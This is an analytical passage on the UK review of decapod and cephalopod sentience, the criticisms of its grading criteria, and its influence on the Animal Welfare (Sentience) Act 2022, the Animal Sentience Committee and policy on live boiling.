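Generalising from a few species is harder to justify for decapods and cephalopods than for mammals. Mammals share the neocortex, so it is reasonable to generalise from rats. Decapod brains, according to the review, vary enormously. Crabs seem to combine information mainly in one pair of brain structures, and lobsters and crayfish in another. Among cephalopods, research on nautiluses is lacking, and they also lack the brain lobes that octopuses use for learning and memory.

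Fish are a better comparison. UK law protects all fish despite doubts about their sentience, so Parliament has already generalised across very different brains. Protecting all cephalopods and decapods would be consistent with that, but it wouldn't show that a nautilus or a king prawn can suffer. The test for extending the Animal Welfare Act refers to animals "of the kind concerned". The evidence on crabs therefore applies to prawns if the kind is "decapod", but there is almost no evidence if the kind is "penaeid shrimp".

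In *The Edge of Sentience*, Birch later placed many farmed prawns in a lower category than crabs and lobsters. The distinction matters because farms produced between 210 billion and 530 billion shrimps and prawns in 2017, according to an estimate cited by Crump, Browning and colleagues in *Invertebrate sentience and sustainable seafood*. The review's blanket recommendation, which does not make this distinction, is easiest to defend as a precaution that keeps the law simple.

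### Criticisms of the framework

Adding up criteria assumes that each contributes something new. In her foreword, Clayton asked whether some of them tend to go together, giving the example of criteria 4 and 8, which both involve painkillers. In an *Animal Sentience* commentary on the 2022 article, Irvine, a philosopher at Cardiff University, also examined how independent the criteria are. Crump and colleagues accept the general point, and had merged several items from an earlier list of pain criteria to avoid counting similar behaviours twice. But some overlap remains, and if criteria 4 and 8 counted as one, octopuses would have six points instead of seven.

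Some criteria are also stronger evidence of sentience than others. Birch and colleagues say that criterion 8 is compelling in its own right, whereas an animal that feels nothing could easily meet criterion 1. They decided against numerical weights because the numbers would be partly arbitrary, and they call the grading scheme a rule of thumb. But counting every criterion equally is itself a weighting, and it gives a lot of weight to anatomy. For example, spiny lobsters reach "some evidence" without meeting any of the behavioural criteria.

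When the review came out, no one had conclusively recorded nociceptors at work in a decapod, so the high confidence on criterion 1 rested on indirect evidence from genes that decapods share with other animals, nociceptors in insects and other relatives, and behaviour. Comstock (2022) objected that none of the studies cited supports high confidence for penaeid shrimps and that three of them raise doubts. If he is right, penaeids meet none of the criteria, though their grade stays the same.

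Negative results have little effect on the grades. In one experiment, Magee and Elwood trained shore crabs with two shelters, one of which gave them shocks. When the crabs could later choose freely, 36 of 66 went first to the safe shelter, a result that could easily be chance. The review kept its grade of high confidence for learning in true crabs because the task was hard and because a laboratory in Buenos Aires had better results with another species. There, crabs that had received shocks in a light chamber were slower to enter it a day later than crabs that had received the same shocks in the dark. Keeping the grade was reasonable, but if a hard task can always explain a failure, it is difficult to see what would lower a grade.

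A more basic objection is that the abilities on the list go with feeling in humans, but nobody has shown that they depend on it. The review itself concedes that an animal could meet every criterion and still feel nothing. Stronger evidence would come from a contrast between conscious and unconscious perception, like the one Birch's proposed masking experiments on bees were meant to find, but the eight criteria don't require one. Briffa (2022), in *Sentience in decapods*, calls the framework a powerful tool for ethical decisions but thinks the question of whether decapods feel may stay open indefinitely.

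Crump, Browning and colleagues (2022), in *Animal sentience research*, replied that most of the commentaries broadly supported their approach, and that a framework for weighing existing evidence is different from a plan for future research. Ng (2022), in *No need for certainty in animal sentience*, agreed that strong evidence is enough to justify protection when the risks to welfare are severe. That argument is a good answer to anyone who demands proof before granting legal protection, but it doesn't fully answer the sceptics, because a grade such as "strong evidence of sentience" still depends on the disputed link between these abilities and feeling.

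### What the authors wanted to change

Birch and colleagues wanted to extend the Animal Welfare Act and also to bring decapods under the 1986 Act on animal experiments, which already covered cephalopods. They also made recommendations on how people catch, sell and kill these animals.

Declawing means removing one or both of a crab's claws and returning the animal to the water. The UK banned the practice in 1986, but an EU regulation overrode the ban in 2000. The review concludes with high confidence that declawing causes suffering, and recommends restoring the ban. Declawed crabs touch and shield the wound, and Crump and colleagues report that about 17% of edible crabs died within 24 hours of having a claw twisted off. Industry representatives told the reviewers that people in the UK trade already disapproved of declawing, so a ban would probably place little burden on the trade, though it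 might also change little in practice.

The review recommends banning live boiling wherever a more humane method is available, unless the animal is first effectively stunned with electricity. Nerve activity in a lobster can continue for up to two and a half minutes in boiling water. This makes the risk of prolonged pain serious, though it doesn't prove that the lobster feels pain for that long. The review prefers stunning followed by a quick method, such as cutting a lobster in half lengthwise or piercing both of a crab's main nerve centres. Even these methods can take 10 to 15 seconds, and the review reports only medium confidence that stunning makes decapods unconscious.

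The review also recommended a ban on selling live decapods to untrained buyers. Online shops were delivering live animals to private homes, where no one could check how buyers stored or killed them.

Birch and colleagues used their strongest language about octopus farming, concluding that "high-welfare octopus farming is impossible". Octopuses are mostly solitary and often attack each other in confined spaces, and no method of killing them is both humane and practical on a large scale. The UK had no octopus farms, so a domestic ban would have had no immediate benefit, and Birch and colleagues suggested that the government could consider banning imports.

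The same five authors, now led by Browning, updated this part of the review in the journal *Animal Welfare* in 2025. The Universities Federation for Animal Welfare (UFAW), the charity behind the journal, summarised their proposals in a press release, *New paper identifies welfare improvements and research priorities for cephalopods and decapods*. According to UFAW, they now call for a ban on nicking, in which handlers cut the tendons of a crab's claws to stop it pinching. In 2021 they had only asked for alternatives. They also want countries where octopus farming is likely, such as Spain and Mexico, to ban it before it starts. As in 2021, they list painkillers and humane slaughter methods among the urgent research needs.

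## How the review changed the Sentience Act, and what followed

The government introduced the Animal Welfare (Sentience) Bill in the House of Lords on 13 May 2021. As introduced, it covered only vertebrates but would give ministers the power to add invertebrates later. In the first main debate, on 16 June, some peers argued that there was already enough evidence to include invertebrates. They also complained about how people store and kill lobsters, crabs and squid, according to UK Parliament's *Animal Welfare (Sentience) Bill completes passage through Parliament* (2022).

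In July the Labour peer Baroness Hayman of Ullock proposed adding cephalopods and decapods to the bill. Lord Moylan, a Conservative, wanted to let ministers add those two groups and no others. Neither amendment succeeded. In a December debate, reproduced by Parallel Parliament, Moylan said he had accepted in July that the two groups would probably be covered, but had expected ministers to add them afterwards by regulations.

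The review came out on 19 November 2021. The same day, the animal welfare minister, Lord Goldsmith, announced that the government would widen the bill, and Lord Benyon, another Defra minister, proposed the change in an amendment paper. The announcement, reproduced in Zac Goldsmith's *Animal Sentience Recognised in Law* (2021), describes the bill's scope as already extended, but the Lords did not agree to the amendment until 6 December, when they passed it without a vote. The Commons finished its work on the bill on 14 March 2022, and it became law with Royal Assent on 28 April, according to UK Parliament.

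### How much the review caused

Benyon told the Lords that Defra had commissioned the review to guide its decision on these animals, so ministers may have held back from Hayman's amendment in July only because they were waiting for the results. In the same debate he called the timing "serendipity", which plays down Defra's part. He said that people had pressed for such work for years and that the report happened to reach the government over the summer, while the bill was going through.

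Defra was also under pressure to look into the question. *Briefing on Decapod Crustaceans in the Animal Welfare (Sentience) Bill*, by Crustacean Compassion, which campaigns for crabs, lobsters and prawns, reports that the group's petition had almost 60,000 signatures and that more than 4,200 people had written to their MPs. Over 50 scientists, vets and public figures had signed its open letter in 2018, and over 50 welfare organisations wanted the bill to cover both groups. A campaign has reason to stress its size, and because the briefing dates from February 2022, some of the letters to MPs may have come too late to matter. But the British Veterinary Association also had a policy of recognising these animals as sentient.

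Agreeing required little of ministers. Goldsmith promised in his announcement that the change would not directly affect shellfish catching or restaurant kitchens, and Benyon gave the fishing industry a similar assurance in the Lords.

The review's central recommendation helps to separate these influences. Birch and colleagues wanted all cephalopods and decapods to count as animals under both the Animal Welfare Act and any future sentience law. Ministers accepted the recommendation for the sentience law on the day the review came out. They left the change to the Animal Welfare Act, which would have exposed people to prosecution, for possible consideration "in due course". Since the evidence was the same for both changes, it can't be the whole explanation for what ministers decided.

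The campaign probably helped prompt Defra to ask the question, and the review probably led ministers to include the animals in the bill itself instead of adding them years later. If the change had cost the fishing industry money, ministers might well have waited despite the same evidence.

Some peers thought the exercise absurd. In *Nick warns of "serious deficiencies" in the Animal Sentience Bill* (2021), the Conservative peer Nick Herbert complained that Parliament was spending time in a pandemic on making sure that no policy could "hurt the feelings of a prawn". Prawns were a fair example, since king prawns met only one of the review's eight criteria. He also objected that the bill did not define sentience, and the final Act doesn't either.

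### What the Act asks of ministers

Section 5 of the *Animal Welfare (Sentience) Act 2022* defines an animal as any vertebrate other than a human, any cephalopod mollusc or any decapod crustacean. Ministers can add other invertebrates by regulations if both Houses of Parliament approve. Unlike the Animal Welfare Act, the Sentience Act does not require them to have scientific evidence before doing so. Benyon said the government would go by the science, but suggested it would probably be at least a decade before anyone proposed another group.

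The Act works through the Animal Sentience Committee, whose members the Secretary of State appoints. The committee may report on any UK government policy, from the first draft to its effects in practice, except where the policy concerns devolved matters. It considers whether the government has had "all due regard" to how the policy might harm the welfare of animals as sentient beings. It can also recommend changes, provided they respect religious rites, cultural traditions and regional heritage. The Lords had voted against such a limit by 74 to 25, but the Commons added one in words that closely follow Article 13, and the Lords accepted it in April 2022.

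Benyon said that "all due regard" meant nothing materially different from "due regard". In his account, the word "all" emphasises that the committee should check whether ministers are considering every relevant factor. Ministers may consider them all and still decide that something else matters more. The 2017 draft bill would have ordered ministers to have this regard, whereas the Act sets up a committee to judge whether they have had it. When the committee publishes a report, the Secretary of State's only duty is to lay a response before Parliament within three months.

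Benyon expected the Animal Sentience Committee to have eight to twelve members and produce six to eight reports a year. In April 2026, about three years after the main sections of the Act came into force, the committee listed six members and ten reports, on subjects including XL Bully dogs, rented housing, online safety and lead ammunition. None of the titles mentions cephalopods or decapods, though the committee has dealt with them in its letters.

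### The report on glue traps

A report on glue traps, which hold rats and mice on a sticky board, shows how the procedure works. A 2022 law banned their use in England except by licensed pest controllers in exceptional circumstances, such as a rodent in an aeroplane cockpit. Shops could still sell them. On 13 March 2026 the committee reported that the government had given animal welfare due regard when Parliament passed that law. But it thought continued sales put buyers at risk of breaking the law, and recommended considering a UK-wide ban on sales.

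Defra replied on 7 September in the UK government's *Government response to Animal Sentience Committee* (2026). It acknowledged that legal sales were a problem, saw merit in a coordinated ban and said it was considering one. It first wanted to see how well a Scottish ban, in force since 1 July, was working. It also pointed out that a ban on sales in England would need a new Act of Parliament, and that it could not make decisions for Wales or Northern Ireland.

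The reply appears to have been late, though the dates alone don't establish this. Counting every day from publication, the three months ended on 12 June, 87 days before the reply. But the Act excludes days when Parliament is dissolved or prorogued (formally closed between sessions), or when both Houses are adjourned for four days or more, so ordinary weekends still count towards the three months. The reply was on time only if about 87 days fell within the excluded periods, which is possible over a spring and summer with several recesses.

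The committee received a detailed public answer and an admission that the current rules might confuse some members of the public, but no decision or date.

### Arguments about the Act's importance

Before the committee had any members, lawyers disagreed about how much to expect from this arrangement. Jowitt (2022), in *Some Thoughts on the Animal Welfare (Sentience) Act 2022*, called the Act potentially far-reaching. Because it does not define "due regard", he argued, the committee could read the phrase broadly and ask whether ministers had chosen the policy that does animals the least harm. That would put strong political pressure on ministers and give MPs a new tool for examining legislation. He also thought it significant that Parliament had built the interests of animals into policymaking in general. Germany's constitution, by comparison, makes protecting animals an aim of the state.

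Jowitt also worried that a more deferential committee might ask only whether ministers had noticed the animals' interests before overriding them. He thought ministers might ignore the committee's advice, as they have often ignored their expert advisers on illegal drugs.

David Illingworth, a reader who commented on the article, went further. He argued that a court could hardly find it unlawful for ministers to reject a recommendation unless the decision was irrational, and that the reasons in the official response would usually be enough to defend it. During the bill's passage, some peers had feared a wave of court cases. If Illingworth is right, that fear was largely unfounded.

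Animal welfare scientists were concerned instead about who would sit on the Animal Sentience Committee. UFAW's *The UK has recognised Animal Sentience in Law* (2022) welcomed the Act but warned that the Secretary of State alone would choose the members and would not have to appoint any animal welfare scientists. The members listed in 2026 include several people with long experience in that field, but the Act still allows a later minister to appoint none.

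The glue traps case fits the cautious reading better than the ambitious one. The committee asked whether ministers had considered welfare, found that they had, and suggested an improvement that ministers were free to postpone. One case isn't enough to show how the committee will use its discretion. But after ten reports, far fewer than Benyon had predicted, it is hard to describe the Act as a major check on government.

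### The recommendations five years later

The Animal Welfare Act still covers only vertebrates. When the government widened the sentience bill in 2021, it let a committee consider octopuses when commenting on government policy, but gave octopus owners, such as restaurants, no new duties towards the animals. Birch was therefore optimistic when he said in LSE's *Octopuses, crabs and lobsters to be recognised as sentient beings* (2021) that the change would help remove a major inconsistency, since octopuses were protected in science but not outside it.

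The Animal Sentience Committee took up the problem in January 2026, when it compared ten pieces of legislation in *welfare implications of legislative differences in the definition of ‘animals’* and called the discrepancies between them unjustifiable on scientific grounds. The law on veterinary surgeons leaves out fish, for instance, while the rules on veterinary medicines include bees. The committee wants Parliament to use the Sentience Act's definition throughout, which would bring cephalopods and decapods under the Animal Welfare Act. It repeated the suggestion in March in *animal welfare strategy for England 2025* (2026).

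A single definition of "animal" for both Acts would be simpler, but it would have greater legal consequences in the Animal Welfare Act than in the Sentience Act. Nobody can go to prison under the Sentience Act, so including all prawns and nautiluses on thin evidence did little harm. The Animal Welfare Act creates criminal offences and sets a scientific test for adding animals. Octopuses and true crabs should pass that test easily, but king prawns might not.

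Decapods also remain outside the 1986 Act on animal experiments. A British laboratory could give crayfish electric shocks, as Fossat and colleagues did, without the licences and ethical review that the Act requires for an octopus. *Regulation of decapods* (Reynolds, 2026), a letter dated 6 March from a Home Office official to the Animals in Science Committee, which advises the government on experiments, outlines a phased approach. Laboratories would first adopt industry-led welfare standards, with training and voluntary reporting. Ministers would then fill any gaps in the guidance before considering legal protection. The letter sets no deadlines. There is a case for preparation, since scientists need to work out how to house, anaesthetise and kill these animals humanely, but a careless laboratory could ignore voluntary standards.

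#### Live boiling

In the section on decapods in its *Animal welfare strategy for England*, published in December 2025, the UK government undertakes to publish guidance on which killing methods comply with existing law, and to clarify that "live boiling is not an acceptable killing method". The section contains neither a ban nor a date, although press reports have given both. The Independent ran the headline *Boiling live lobsters to be banned in animal rights reforms*, and FoodNavigator's *Why live boiling crustaceans is set to be banned in the UK* (2026) gave 2030 as the date. That date may come from the strategy as a whole, which aims for a step change in animal welfare by 2030.

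The existing law is the 2015 regulations on killing, which forbid causing avoidable pain, distress or suffering. Campaigners argue that the Sentience Act removes the doubt about whether these regulations protect crabs. They reason that if a crab is sentient and a trained person can kill it in seconds by other means, its suffering in boiling water is avoidable, so boiling is already illegal. Restaurant Online's *Live boiling of crustaceans ruled incompatible with welfare law* (2025) reports that a foundation had put this argument to Defra before the strategy came out and was prepared to go to court.

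If the argument is right, Benyon's assurance that the bill would not change the rules for businesses was true only in a narrow sense, because recognising decapods as sentient made it much harder to claim that boiling complied with those rules. A cook might still dispute what counts as avoidable suffering, since electrical stunners are expensive. But spiking a crab or splitting a lobster needs skill more than equipment, and the regulations already require anyone who kills these animals to have that skill.

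The shellfish industry accepts part of this reasoning. In January 2026 its trade body, the Shellfish Association of Great Britain (SAGB, 2026), wrote that the regulations seem to apply but that the government had never explained what they mean in practice. The Staff Canteen's *UK government maintains plan to end boiling of live crustaceans* told chefs there was still no ban, timetable or guidance. In July, according to UK Human Rights Blog's *Decapod Crustaceans under the Law* (2026), the Animal Law Foundation and others asked the Welsh Government to issue its own guidance, and still cited the English guidance as a commitment.

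#### The other recommendations and the open letter

The strategy's actions on decapods and cephalopods don't cover declawing (twisting the claws off live crabs), the sale of live animals to untrained buyers or octopus farming. Besides the guidance on killing, the government promises to gather more evidence on how people handle these animals between catch and slaughter. There is a real gap in the evidence. UFAW said in 2022 that scientists still did not know how to slaughter many of these animals humanely, and its sister charity had put over £1.2 million into research on stunning them on a commercial scale. But a lack of data on supply chains is a weak reason to delay a ban on declawing.

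New zoo standards have given octopuses one practical protection. From May 2027, aquariums in Great Britain will no longer be allowed to let visitors touch cephalopods or fish, because handling harms them.

On 26 November 2026, 126 academics and professionals published an open letter to Defra ministers. The philosopher Veit (2026), who signed it, reproduced it in *Breaking News*. Andrew Crump, who co-wrote the review, is the first signatory listed. The signatories ask the government to bring other laws into line with the Sentience Act, as the committee had recommended, and to set up a clear process for deciding when new evidence should lead to a formal review of another group of animals. Their main concern is insects, which farmers now raise for food and livestock feed. Ministers can add insects to the Act, but they have no standing procedure for deciding when to consider it.

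One of the two ministers addressed is Baroness Hayman of Ullock, whose department could act on the review's recommendation on the Animal Welfare Act. She had tried to add crabs and octopuses to the bill in July 2021, and in the December debate she read out the recommendation and told the Lords that it "could not be clearer".

### What the Centre took over

The review gave Birch a method he could bring to the Centre, which was to collect the existing studies, grade them by published criteria, and give lawmakers a proposal specific enough to write into a bill. The Centre's priorities are invertebrates, the effects of AI on animals, and changing people's attitudes, and the method suits some of these much better than others.

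Invertebrates are the obvious candidates for further reviews of this kind. Researchers have already applied the eight criteria to bees, and the Sentience Act gives ministers a simple way to add a group. The five-author update of the review, published in the year the Centre opened, still uses the method. But no department has commissioned a review of insects, and no pending bill depends on one. Birch and colleagues had both a commission and a pending bill in 2021, and what happened to their other recommendations suggests that this helped a great deal.

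The planned code of practice on AI departs further from the review's method. The eight criteria help establish whether an animal can feel, but a code for AI companies has to address how their products affect animals, including many whose sentience nobody disputes. The code would also be addressed to companies rather than Parliament, and they could adopt or abandon it without legislation.

Restaurant Online cites a YouGov poll in which almost 80% of the British public found it unacceptable to boil crabs and lobsters alive if they experience pain, while FoodNavigator puts opposition to live boiling at 65%. The questions may have differed in ways other than the mention of pain, but the gap suggests that evidence of pain could change some people's minds.

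The Centre also intends to help campaigning organisations design better interventions, which is a bigger change of role. Defra paid for the 2021 review, but the Centre is funded by a foundation that wants a move away from intensive animal farming. If Defra ever asks the Centre to review the evidence on farmed insects, the companies that farm them will have grounds to ask for a second opinion, even if the Centre's research is sound.
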